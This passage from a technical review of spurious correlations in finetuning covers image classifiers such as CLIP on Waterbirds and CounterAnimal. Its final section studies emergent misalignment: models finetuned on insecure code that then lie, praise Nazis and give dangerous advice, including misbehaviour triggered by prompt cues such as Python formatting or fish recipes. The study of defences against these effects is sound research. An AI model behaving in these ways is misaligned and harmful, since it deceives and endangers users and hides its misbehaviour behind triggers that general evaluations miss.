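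They illustrate the effect with artificial data. The core feature and the cue are equally noisy, but the cue is five times as large and agrees with the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples. The data also contain many pure-noise features. An ordinary linear classifier used the cue for most examples and fitted the exceptions with the noise features, in effect memorising them. After whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect even in the worst group, as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. With more noise features, accuracy declined but stayed well above the ordinary classifier's.

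A theorem gives the weights that the whitened classifier approaches in very large datasets with more noise features than examples. Write σ² for the variance of the noise in the core feature and the cue, ζ for 1 + σ², and ρ for the correlation between cue and label. The core feature then contributes (ζ − ρ²)/(ζ² − ρ²) to the score and the cue contributes ρσ²/(ζ² − ρ²), whatever the original size of the cue. With σ² = 0.01, as in the artificial data, the contributions are:

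| Agreement between cue and label | Core feature | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Approaching 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under these assumptions, the background cue would hardly matter in Waterbirds, where it matches the bird type in 95% of training images. But in real features, one direction can mix bird and background, and the theorem does not cover cases where the core feature is noisier than the cue. Holstege and colleagues report that whitening also improved robustness on standard benchmarks and when they added it to existing methods such as DFR.

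As the agreement approaches 100%, the two contributions become equal, and a waterbird on land again scores close to a tie. Whitening removes the advantage a cue gets from its size, but the head still needs counterexamples to distinguish the cue from the core feature.

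## When the pretrained model already relies on the cue

On Waterbirds, zero-shot CLIP misclassifies almost half of the images in its worst group, even before any finetuning on the biased training set. A finetuned model that stays close to CLIP makes similar mistakes. Some methods therefore preserve only part of what the model learned in pretraining and use language to specify which part.

### Biases that survive finetuning

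In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues tested whether a bias introduced during pretraining carries over to new tasks. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, left the labels unchanged, and pretrained a network on the modified dataset. They then adapted the network to other datasets that contained no yellow squares. Finally, they added the square to test images that the network had classified correctly and counted how many it now misclassified.

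Networks pretrained with the square consistently made more of these errors than networks pretrained on clean ImageNet. The effect was strongest when the features were frozen and only a new head was trained, but it remained after full finetuning. The linear analysis of finetuning predicts this, because no finetuning image contains a yellow square, so the new data can't correct the network's response to one.

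The researchers then put the square on random images of every class in the new dataset, so it no longer predicted the label. Full finetuning now removed the bias, but training a new head on frozen features did not remove it completely. Freezing protects features from biased data, but it also prevents unbiased data from correcting them. The bias probably remained because some frozen features respond both to the square and to properties the head needs, as some features in Le and colleagues' skin lesion study responded to both patches and lesions.

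Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones on CelebA portraits in which most of the men were old and most of the women young. They then adapted it to a dataset of women only, half of them old, but the network still tended to call men old. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also finetuned on portraits of women, and their CLIP model handled men well afterwards. Neither adaptation dataset included men, so how each model treated them depended on the pretrained model, which was biased only in Salman and colleagues' experiment. Adding equal numbers of old and young men to their adaptation dataset did not fully remove the bias when the features were frozen.

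Biases that nobody introduced deliberately can also persist through finetuning. ImageNet networks associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls and a mesh pattern with chain-link fences. CIFAR-10 has neither class, yet overlaying these features on test images changed the predictions of networks pretrained on ImageNet and finetuned on CIFAR-10, but not those of networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

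### CLIP and animals in unusual surroundings

CLIP's pretraining data are much larger and more varied than ImageNet, but they have regularities of their own. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for these in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* by building a test set, CounterAnimal, from photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. They labelled each photograph's background by hand and measured a CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy for each combination of animal and background. They kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds, then grouped photographs with the best background as easy and those with the worst as hard. The final set covers 45 kinds of animal in 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those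 on grass.

| Model | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to select the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Filtered web data (DFN) | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Filtered web data (DataComp) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
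| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |

All the CLIP models did worse on the hard group, including those not used to select it. Larger models and carefully filtered data reduced the drop, but more data alone did not. Wang and colleagues also found that ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP models. Two networks of the same size in the table are equally accurate on the easy group, but the ImageNet model is more than four points better on the hard group.

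That comparison favours the ImageNet models because its hard photographs were selected for being difficult for a CLIP model. *From What to How* (2025) used a different selection, including 50 known artifacts of particular datasets, and got a different ranking. It found CLIP more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers, though much worse when images contained misleading text. Which kind of model seems less biased depends on which models' mistakes were used to build the test set.

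Background may also account for only part of the drop. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi identified the image regions behind each prediction by hiding groups of similar patches from CLIP and measuring how much its score fell. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy group and 46.6% of the hard one, but they attributed only 6% of the easy group's errors and 7% of the hard group's to the background. On these figures, background errors affect about 2.0% of the easy images and 3.4% of the hard ones, which explains only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

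The method probably underestimates the effect of the background because it identifies regions that support the predicted class, not regions that lead the model to choose that class over another. The animal itself may produce high scores for both jaguar and cheetah, while the grass determines which score is higher. Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings, and CLIP's accuracy fell by almost 24 points on average. Flaws in the edited images may explain some of the drop, but it exceeded 50 points for several classes.

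*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested whether the background explains the accuracy gap between the CounterAnimal groups, using a method called OCCAM that isolates the object before classifying it. For two large CLIP models trained on filtered data, the gap stayed at about 10 points and 6 points with or without OCCAM, so something other than the background must contribute. Unusual poses and distances could plausibly contribute, since an animal photographed against the sky is usually flying. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP has difficulty with some combinations of animal and background, but its accuracy drops overstate how much CLIP relies on the background.

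### A head that attends to text on X-rays

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from them through attention heads, each of which gives every patch a weight. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined the 144 heads of a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, using 200 chest X-rays. Hospitals often stamp codes and names in the corners of X-rays. In 123 of the images, one head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention as the centre. When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic tissue, this head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those 123 images and stayed the same in the other 77.

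After 15 epochs of finetuning all the layers, the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi explain that if the annotations correlate with disease in the training data, finetuning creates no pressure to suppress the head and may even reinforce it.

The network was pretrained on ordinary photographs, so it had not learned to read hospital codes. The head probably responds to small areas of high contrast, which text produces. The researchers found that contrast in the corner predicted the head's behaviour, but brightness did not.

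A head that attends to text also does not necessarily affect the diagnosis. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled such a head in a classifier finetuned on X-rays, the prediction changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. When they disabled two more heads along with it, the prediction changed for 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the result is equally consistent with a classifier that makes little use of the text. The study shows that a pretrained mechanism can survive full finetuning, but not that the classifier relied on it.

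### StarFT and its captions

If preserving all pretrained features also preserves biases, a method could instead single out the cue and control only the model's response to it. In *StarFT* (2025), Kim, Jeong and colleagues use words to do this for CLIP. A weakness of FLYP, which finetunes CLIP with its pretraining loss, motivated their work. CLIP finetuned on ImageNet with FLYP was less accurate than the original CLIP on both minority groups of Waterbirds (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land). Finetuning on ordinary photographs had apparently made the model depend more on the background.

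A language model, GPT-3.5, supplies the cue words in three steps:

1. The researchers ask it for possible spurious correlations in classifying natural images. It answers with general concepts such as "background", "texture" and "resolution".
2. They ask for 20 keywords for each concept, repeat the question three times and remove duplicates.
3. They ask it to turn the keywords into phrases that fit a caption, such as "in the snow" or "on the beach".

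The main experiments use only the background phrases. During finetuning, each image i in a batch has its ordinary caption, such as "a photo of a husky", and a second caption sᵢ with a randomly chosen phrase added. The contrastive loss uses only the ordinary captions. The penalty compares each image with the added captions of the other classes in the batch, and turns the similarities into probabilities:

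qᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢ·sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(xᵢ·sₖ/τ).

Here xᵢ and sⱼ stand for the features of image i and caption j, the sum runs over captions whose class differs from that of the image, and τ is a scaling constant. The frozen zero-shot model gives a second set of probabilities, q̃ᵢ, for the same image and captions. The full loss is

contrastive loss + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ KL(q̃ᵢ ‖ qᵢ),

with λ = 0.5 at the start on ImageNet and a gradual decline during training.

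Suppose the image shows a husky in snow. The captions below belong to other classes, so one can fit better than another mainly because of the setting. The probabilities are invented.

| Caption | Zero-shot model | Finetuned model, more responsive to snow | Finetuned model, less responsive to snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a tabby cat in the snow | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| A photo of a beaver on the beach | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
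| A photo of a toaster in a rainforest | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Penalty (KL divergence) | 0 | 0.105 | 0.081 |

The penalty discourages the model from responding more strongly to snow than CLIP did, but it discourages a weaker response almost as much. StarFT is designed to stop finetuning from increasing the model's reliance on a cue, and it does not directly reduce the reliance the pretrained model already had.

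On ImageNet and its four usual variants, StarFT had the highest average accuracy under distribution shift for both CLIP model sizes. The other penalty methods in the comparison, CAR-FT and CaRot, do not target specific cues.

| Method | ViT-B/16: ImageNet | ViT-B/16: average of variants | ViT-L/14: ImageNet | ViT-L/14: average of variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
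| Ordinary finetuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 84.7% | 65.2% |
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% | 86.2% | 72.8% |
| CAR-FT | 81.9% | 62.5% | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 63.4% | 87.0% | 75.6% |
| StarFT | 82.9% | 64.4% | 86.4% | 76.1% |

(For CaRot with the smaller model, Kim and colleagues print an average of 63.7%, but its four results average 63.4%.)

Most of this gain comes from keeping the model's answers close to zero-shot CLIP's, and the cue words add little. Applying the penalty to ordinary captions raised the smaller model's average from 60.6% with FLYP to 63.2%. Adding random words to the captions raised it to 63.8%, and adding background phrases raised it to 64.2%. Phrases about texture or resolution did slightly better than phrases about background. In Morelli and colleagues' experiments, a plain penalty on changes in the last layer's features, which involves no words, averaged 64.5% on the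 same variants.

### StarFT on group benchmarks

In the second set of results, which concerns cues more directly, Kim and colleagues tested the ImageNet-finetuned models on three datasets with labeled groups, without further training. They used class descriptions as the classification head. The groups in PACS are art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches, and those in CIFAR-10.02 are similar photographs from two sources.

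| Accuracy | Zero-shot | Ordinary finetuning | FLYP | CAR-FT | CaRot | StarFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 25.9% | 27.1% | 21.5% | 24.8% | 27.1% | 40.2% |
| Waterbirds, average | 87.1% | 85.6% | 87.2% | 86.6% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| PACS, worst group | 87.4% | 87.6% | 86.0% | 87.2% | 88.5% | 89.1% |
| PACS, average | 93.0% | 91.6% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 94.2% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10.02, worst group | 47.0% | 62.5% | 61.0% | 63.5% | 63.0% | 64.5% |
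| CIFAR-10.02, average | 87.0% | 85.7% | 88.2% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 90.2% |

In the worst group of Waterbirds, StarFT leads the next best methods by 13 points, compared with a point or less on the other two datasets. The penalty keeps the model's response to scenery near its original strength, so the improvement over zero-shot CLIP must come from something else. ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so finetuning may have strengthened bird features while the penalty kept scenery features from strengthening too. The ablation with random words covers only the ImageNet variants, so we can't tell from it whether the background phrases mattered more on Waterbirds.

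Even so, 40.2% is worse than guessing between two classes. Zero-shot CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also varies between experiments, from 25.9% here to 51.3% in Zaazou and Thomas's, which used different weights. StarFT's 14-point gain is smaller than this difference.

The test also measures whether finetuning on ImageNet makes a model worse at separating birds from backgrounds. StarFT never trained on the Waterbirds images, so the test doesn't show what happens when the finetuning data link the two. On those data, the penalty would discourage the model from relying more on the background, but like L2-SP, it would also limit what the model could learn from the counterexamples.

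StarFT's penalty leaves out captions of the image's own class because CLIP's confidence in the correct class is unreliable on tasks it does poorly. On iWildCam, the wildlife dataset on which zero-shot CLIP is weakest, leaving out these captions raised the F1 score under distribution shift from 35.0 to 37.1.

### Describing the core feature

In *Dual Risk Minimization*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) use language in the opposite way, to describe what the model should keep. They asked GPT-4 for a short visual description of each class, without the surroundings. It described a cougar, for example, as a large, tawny cat with a muscular build and a small head.

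CLIP matches images to such descriptions differently than it matches them to ordinary captions. For one picture of a balance beam, altering the background lowered the similarity to "an image of balance beam" by 29%, while altering the beam raised it by 8%. The similarity to a description of the beam fell by 2% when the background was altered and by 57% when the beam was. For this picture, CLIP therefore matched the description mainly to the beam itself and the class name mainly to the scene where a balance beam usually appears.

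Dual risk minimisation (DRM) adds a term based on these descriptions to FLYP's loss:

R(θ; ordinary captions) + λ · R_c(θ; core descriptions).

The first term trains the model to predict the correct label. The second trains it to match targets that zero-shot CLIP computes before finetuning. For image x and class y, let ξ(x, y) be the exponential of the scaled similarity between the image and the description. The researchers rescale it within each class:

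γ(x, y) = (ξ(x, y) − min ξ) / (max ξ − min ξ),

where the minimum and maximum run over all training images of class y. The target probability of the correct class is γ, and the other classes share the rest in proportion to their own γ. A clear photograph of a cougar might have a target of 0.9 for "cougar", and one in which only its tail is visible a target of 0.2. The model then has less reason to become certain about the second image by using the forest around it.

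The first term remains because context can be useful. If snow hides most of a pair of skis, the slope and the skier's clothes are good evidence that skis are there. Li, Xie and colleagues start by trying to minimise the average loss while keeping the loss in the worst possible setting below a limit. They can't measure that worst loss from a single training set, so they use the second term as a proxy. At test time, the method averages the predictions from both kinds of caption.

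| Method (CLIP ViT-B/16) | ImageNet: in-distribution / shifted | iWildCam, F1: in-distribution / shifted | FMoW: in-distribution / worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP-FT | 81.8% / 60.5% | 49.7 / 34.7 | 68.4% / 40.4% |
| L2-SP | 81.6% / 57.9% | 48.6 / 35.3 | 68.6% / 39.4% |
| FLYP | 82.6% / 60.2% | 52.2 / 35.6 | 68.6% / 41.3% |
| DRM | 82.0% / 63.2% | 54.1 / 40.0 | 68.7% / 45.9% |

(The shifted ImageNet figure here includes ObjectNet, so it is not comparable with the averages for StarFT.)

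DRM's largest gains are on iWildCam and FMoW, where CLIP's predictions are poor. This suggests that the descriptions help in a way that staying close to CLIP does not. On iWildCam with a larger CLIP model, FLYP scored 41.9 under shift, training with only the second term scored 46.3, and the full method scored 49.2. Part of the full method's gain comes from averaging, since it scored 45.1 with ordinary captions alone and 47.2 with descriptions alone.

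None of these benchmarks labels a known spurious cue, so they don't show that DRM made the model rely less on one. In iWildCam, the background is a likely cue because each camera stays in one place, but new cameras also bring different lighting and angles, so accuracy on them doesn't isolate reliance on the background. The targets also come from CLIP. If CLIP associates the words "webbed feet" with water, a duck in a forest gets a low target, and the second term preserves that bias along with the core feature.

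### Separating a named cue from the class

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing language on the original problem, because it finetunes CLIP on the biased Waterbirds images. The method adds several terms to CLIP's contrastive loss. Two of them pull together the features of images or captions of the same class and push different classes apart. Another does the same for groups defined by class and cue, so that "waterbird on water" and "waterbird on land" become separate. Applying this last term to images requires a background label for each one, but applying it to captions alone requires only the name of the cue. The researchers froze both encoders and trained only the projections that map their outputs into the shared feature space.

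| Method | ResNet-50: worst group / average | ViT-L/14: worst group / average |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 44.9% / 90.8% | 34.0% / 88.5% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 54.4% / 93.5% | 58.1% / 96.8% |
| Contrastive finetuning | 77.1% / 81.3% | 89.7% / 97.2% |
| Group DRO | 73.7% / 83.3% | 90.8% / 94.1% |
| Cue separated in captions | 77.5% / 84.7% | 89.7% / 97.1% |
| Cue separated in images | 77.5% / 83.2% | 90.5% / 96.9% |

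Yang and colleagues emphasise that their method raises worst-group accuracy by 23 and 32 points over ordinary finetuning. Contrastive finetuning without mentioning the cue accounts for almost all of these gains. Naming the cue in captions added 0.4 points for one model and nothing for the other. The researchers also stopped training when worst-group accuracy on validation images peaked, so even the version that needs no labelled training images used group labels for validation.

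They see a clearer benefit in which parts of the image the predictions rely on. They drew heat maps of the regions that supported each prediction and measured how well these matched the bird's position, compared with the heat map of the competing class. For the ResNet-50, the worst group's score rose from 0.13 with contrastive finetuning to 0.50 with the cue separated in captions. For the larger model, it rose only from 0.70 to 0.71. A model whose predictions are based on the bird should be more accurate against scenery that neither group contains. However, heat maps are an imperfect guide to what a model uses, and the accuracy figures show no such advantage on the Waterbirds test set.

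### Who can name the cue

StarFT and Yang and colleagues' method need a name for the cue, while DRM needs a description of the core feature. For natural photographs, a language model can supply either. DRM scored 39.2 on iWildCam with descriptions from Llama-3 8B, a small open model, close to the 40.0 it scored with descriptions from GPT-4. But StarFT's prompt to GPT-3.5 mentions only natural images, and the answers would not include a hospital's code in the corner of an X-ray or a coloured patch beside a skin lesion. Someone who knows the data would have to name those cues.

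Yang and colleagues look for unknown cues in the data instead. They run an object detector on the training images and compare the model's accuracy on images with and without each object. CLIP's accuracy on baby pacifiers was more than 60 points lower when no baby was in the picture. A person must still judge whether such a gap reflects a spurious cue. Accuracy on taxis may also fall when they are not yellow, for example, but colour is a reasonable clue to a taxi. The detector finds only objects, so it misses cues such as lighting.

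A name also has to correspond to something that CLIP can separate in an image. It can do this for babies, water and land. Can openers were harder to separate from cans, because the two often appear together and both are shiny metal. On images of can openers, the zero-shot model's worst-group accuracy was 75%. It fell to 68% after finetuning with the cue separated in captions, and to 72% with the cue separated in images. Rare medical terms may have no reliable counterpart in CLIP's features, and Yang and colleagues recommend labelling images in such cases. The core feature can also be hard to describe. A cougar is easy to describe, but no short description fits every "landbird", because that class includes every bird that is not a waterbird.

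Mentioning the cue in the training captions does not by itself stop CLIP from relying on it. Wang and colleagues built a dataset in which 80% of the objects in each class had the same background colour, and finetuned CLIP on it with its contrastive loss. One version of the captions named only the object, and another named both the object and the colour. Neither version made CLIP noticeably more robust to a change in the colours than ordinary finetuning did. The words "red background" in a caption indicate that red is present, but not that CLIP should ignore it when predicting the class.

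Language can also be unnecessary. You, Min and colleagues pursue robustness across groups without annotations in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024). The pretrained model also does not rely on every cue. Yang and colleagues left CelebA out of their experiments because zero-shot CLIP was no less accurate on blond men than on other groups. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' poor results after finetuning CLIP on CelebA therefore probably came from the finetuning data. Staying close to CLIP is a reasonable defence for hair colour, but it preserves much of the problem for birds and scenery. A developer can find out which case applies by measuring the zero-shot model's accuracy in each group before finetuning, which takes a few hundred images with labelled cues.

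## Language models finetuned on narrow data

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a spurious cue can at most make it choose the wrong label. A chat model writes whole answers, and each training answer demonstrates several things, such as how to do the task, what tone to take and how much weight to give the reader's interests. Finetuning on a few thousand answers of one kind can change all of these, even in conversations unrelated to the task.

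### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and other chat models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The models then behaved badly outside programming too, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear in their controls, where the code was secure or the user wanted insecure code for educational purposes (summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad legal, medical and security advice, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

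Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat this as a spurious correlation. To produce the insecure code, Betley and colleagues had asked a language model for subtle, hidden flaws, as if from a malicious programmer. Every training example therefore shows both the task and a malicious persona, and the data give a model no way to tell the two apart. For a prompt x and an answer y, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues write

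P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x),

where p runs over the personas that the model can adopt. Before finetuning, P(p | x) depends on the context, so a question from a child brings out a teacher's voice. Finetuning raises the probability of the malicious persona for every prompt. Suppose that this persona answers everyday questions harmfully half of the time and the others never do. If its probability rises from 0.1% to 20%, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.05% to 10%.

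In the training data, the persona is like an image background. It accompanies the task only because of how someone collected the examples, and it does so in every example, as the background does in the version of Waterbirds without counterexamples.

The persona is part of the model's output, while a Waterbirds background is part of the input. A Waterbirds classifier fails when the background points to the wrong label, but the persona can appear after prompts that share nothing with the training data. Such prompts are out of support, and the original model already answers them well, so staying close to it should help more here than on Waterbirds. The task is also harder to separate from the unintended property than a bird is from its background, because hiding flaws in someone's code is itself malicious. For bad medical advice, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues concede that the task and the misalignment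 "cannot be cleanly separated".

### A penalty on changed predictions

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a company could build into a finetuning service, where customers supply the data. One of them adds a KL penalty to the usual loss:

L = L_CE(θ) + λ · D_KL(θ, θ₀).

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives higher probability to the training answers. At each position in an answer, the finetuned model θ and the original model θ₀ both assign probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and D_KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty uses only the finetuning data. It also takes little extra memory, because the researchers trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them,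 so switching the correction off gives the original model's predictions.

They used four datasets: Betley and colleagues' insecure code and three collections of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They trained on 5,400 of the 6,000 harmful examples in each. Afterwards they asked the model 24 open-ended questions on unrelated topics, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

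Besides the KL penalty, the comparison included LDIFS, the penalty on feature distance, applied here to every fifth layer, and three other defences:

- Persona vectors add an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to supply it themselves.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, and leaves this instruction out afterwards.
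- Mixing adds 5% harmless examples. The best version selects examples whose answers deliberately misaligned models predict much worse than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Each cell shows the share of answers that were misaligned, first for questions unrelated to the training data and then for questions in the same field as the training data.

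| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1% / 3.0% | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.2% | 0.1% / 1.9% |
| No defence | 4.0% / 51.6% | 25.3% / 22.7% | 19.8% / 51.7% | 26.3% / 16.8% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.4% / 25.7% | 2.2% / 8.7% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 2.0% / 6.6% |
| LDIFS | 3.6% / 53.0% | 26.8% / 22.0% | 20.2% / 51.3% | 24.4% / 17.7% |
| Persona vectors | 0.1% / 51.3% | 1.0% / 3.9% | 0.2% / 29.7% | 1.8% / 6.2% |
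| Inoculation prompting | 1.9% / 53.2% | 16.5% / 18.1% | 9.8% / 52.5% | 17.9% / 14.7% |
| Mixing, selected examples | 0.3% / 52.8% | 0.8% / 21.7% | 1.5% / 52.4% | 1.3% / 18.2% |

Kaczér and colleagues want finetuning to cause little broad misalignment while still teaching the model the narrow task, since a customer may have good reasons to train a model on, say, insecure code. The KL penalty removed at least 90% of the broad misalignment on every dataset. It also cut the share of incoherent answers to unrelated questions from 11–23% to about 2% or less. But it also suppressed much of what the training data taught. Each score comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

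Averaging over the four datasets shows how the strength of the penalty affects both figures:

| λ | Misaligned, unrelated questions | Misaligned, field of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 2.3% |

Only the code dataset had a setting that achieved both aims. With λ = 0.03, broad misalignment fell from 4.0% to 0.5%, while insecure code remained about as common as without a penalty. On the other three datasets, any penalty strong enough to remove the broad misalignment also removed most or much of the narrow kind. One would expect this from a penalty that acts on the finetuning prompts, where the narrow behaviour is the main thing that changes.

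LDIFS had almost no effect at any strength λ from 0.01 to 1. The second figures did not change either, so the penalty was probably too weak to restrain the model, and a larger λ might have given a different result. Penalising distance may also have a deeper problem. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can become broadly misaligned with a smaller change in its weights than it needs to become misaligned in only one field. A penalty on distance in weights, such as L2-SP, would then favour broad misalignment.

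The pattern was similar in a model with 32 billion parameters. Without a defence, it was misaligned more often, averaging 30.3% on unrelated questions, and the KL penalty lowered this to 2.8%. On questions in the field of the training data, the penalty lowered misalignment from 44.4% to 18.7%.

### What the penalty costs on legitimate tasks

To test whether the defences obstruct harmless learning, Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems in which the symbols change meaning. When + and × are swapped, for example, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 becomes 8 + 2 − 2, or 8. They also finetuned the 7B model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, with a range over three kinds of swap.

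| Training | Usual arithmetic | Swapped symbols | Faroese questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.8% | 0–1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 37.0% | 30–38% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 48.2% | 0–1% | 44.6% |
| LDIFS | 36.0% | 29–38% | 39.5% |
| Persona vectors | 36.8% | 32–39% | 48.8% |
| Mixing, selected examples | 37.1% | 33–38% | 40.3% |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped symbols, yet it learned the Faroese task at least as well as without the penalty. This is probably because the original model assigns a high probability to 4 + 2 being 6, so every correct answer under the new rules is heavily penalized. The Faroese answers are phrases taken from a given text, and the original model may already assign them a fairly high probability. The penalty therefore hinders learning much more when the new task contradicts what the model learned in pretraining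 than when it only adds to it.

Reinforcement learning gave an intermediate result. On school mathematics problems, a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a penalty of λ = 0.1, but fell to 61.3% with λ = 1. Persona vectors reduced accuracy more, to as low as 38.3%, while mixing in harmless examples did not reduce it.

Stopping early also keeps a model close to the original, and it takes less compute. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved checkpoints every five steps during short finetuning runs of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models on insecure code. On average, misalignment appeared after the models had completed 93% of their learning of the task. In 71% of the cases with misalignment, an earlier checkpoint avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. For CLIP on tinted images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues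 found that short runs lost more accuracy for the robustness they gained.

Another option is to prepare the model with an extra training stage before finetuning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), this stage reduced misaligned answers outside the field of the finetuning data from 41% to 17% after finetuning on risky advice. Inoculation prompting worked about as well outside that field and better within it.

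### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

Developers choosing λ for a language model can ask it general questions and see whether its answers have become worse. Unlike developers finetuning a bird classifier, they do not need images with labelled backgrounds. However, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) shows that a model can pass this test and still be misaligned when a prompt resembles the training data.

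In one experiment, researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to general questions were misaligned, and at most 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. But when the same questions came with an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code in the data.

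Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, instead of mixing the two, had a similar outcome. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions but still gave some when a prompt suggested programming. Even after training on the educational examples, which had seemed safe in the original study, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

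Here the cue is part of the input, as it is with image backgrounds. Harmless conversations contradict the rule "always be malicious", but the mixed data perfectly fit the rule "be malicious when the prompt looks like programming". A more direct test used recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and no other dish did. When fish recipes made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip and to none from someone bored on a road trip.

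Inoculation prompting can leave a similar trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes it as the leading defence but notes that restoring or paraphrasing the training instruction brings the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues found that even instructions with the opposite meaning could do so. They also report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), and that Anthropic has begun to use it in training its Claude models. The models in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments learned from their own answers, which included written reasoning, unlike most of the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained. In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, training on a model's own answers and including written reasoning each weakened the trigger but did not reliably remove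 it.

Dubiński and colleagues point out that the best defence in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison is also a form of data mixing, so models trained with it may still have misalignment of this kind despite low misalignment rates on general questions. Dubiński and colleagues did not test KL penalties. A KL penalty might leave a weaker trigger than mixing does, because it also weakens the behaviour on the finetuning prompts, but an experiment would be needed to check this.

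### Removing a direction or freezing its use

A KL penalty resists every change in the model's predictions, wanted or unwanted. If the unwanted change lies along a single direction in the model's activations, a method could act on that direction alone. Casademunt and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name concept ablation finetuning (CAFT). They look for directions that stand for an unwanted concept, either among the principal components of the activations or in a sparse autoencoder, and remove them while finetuning. If v is such a direction, with length 1, an activation h becomes

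h − (v·h)v,

and the model has to learn the task without it. The choice of directions requires someone to interpret candidates for each new model.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that ablation removes more than it should, because the original model may use the same direction for good purposes. For instance, a model that reviews code needs some representation of malicious intent to recognise an attack. Their method, GRASP, leaves the direction in place and prevents finetuning from increasing the model's use of it.

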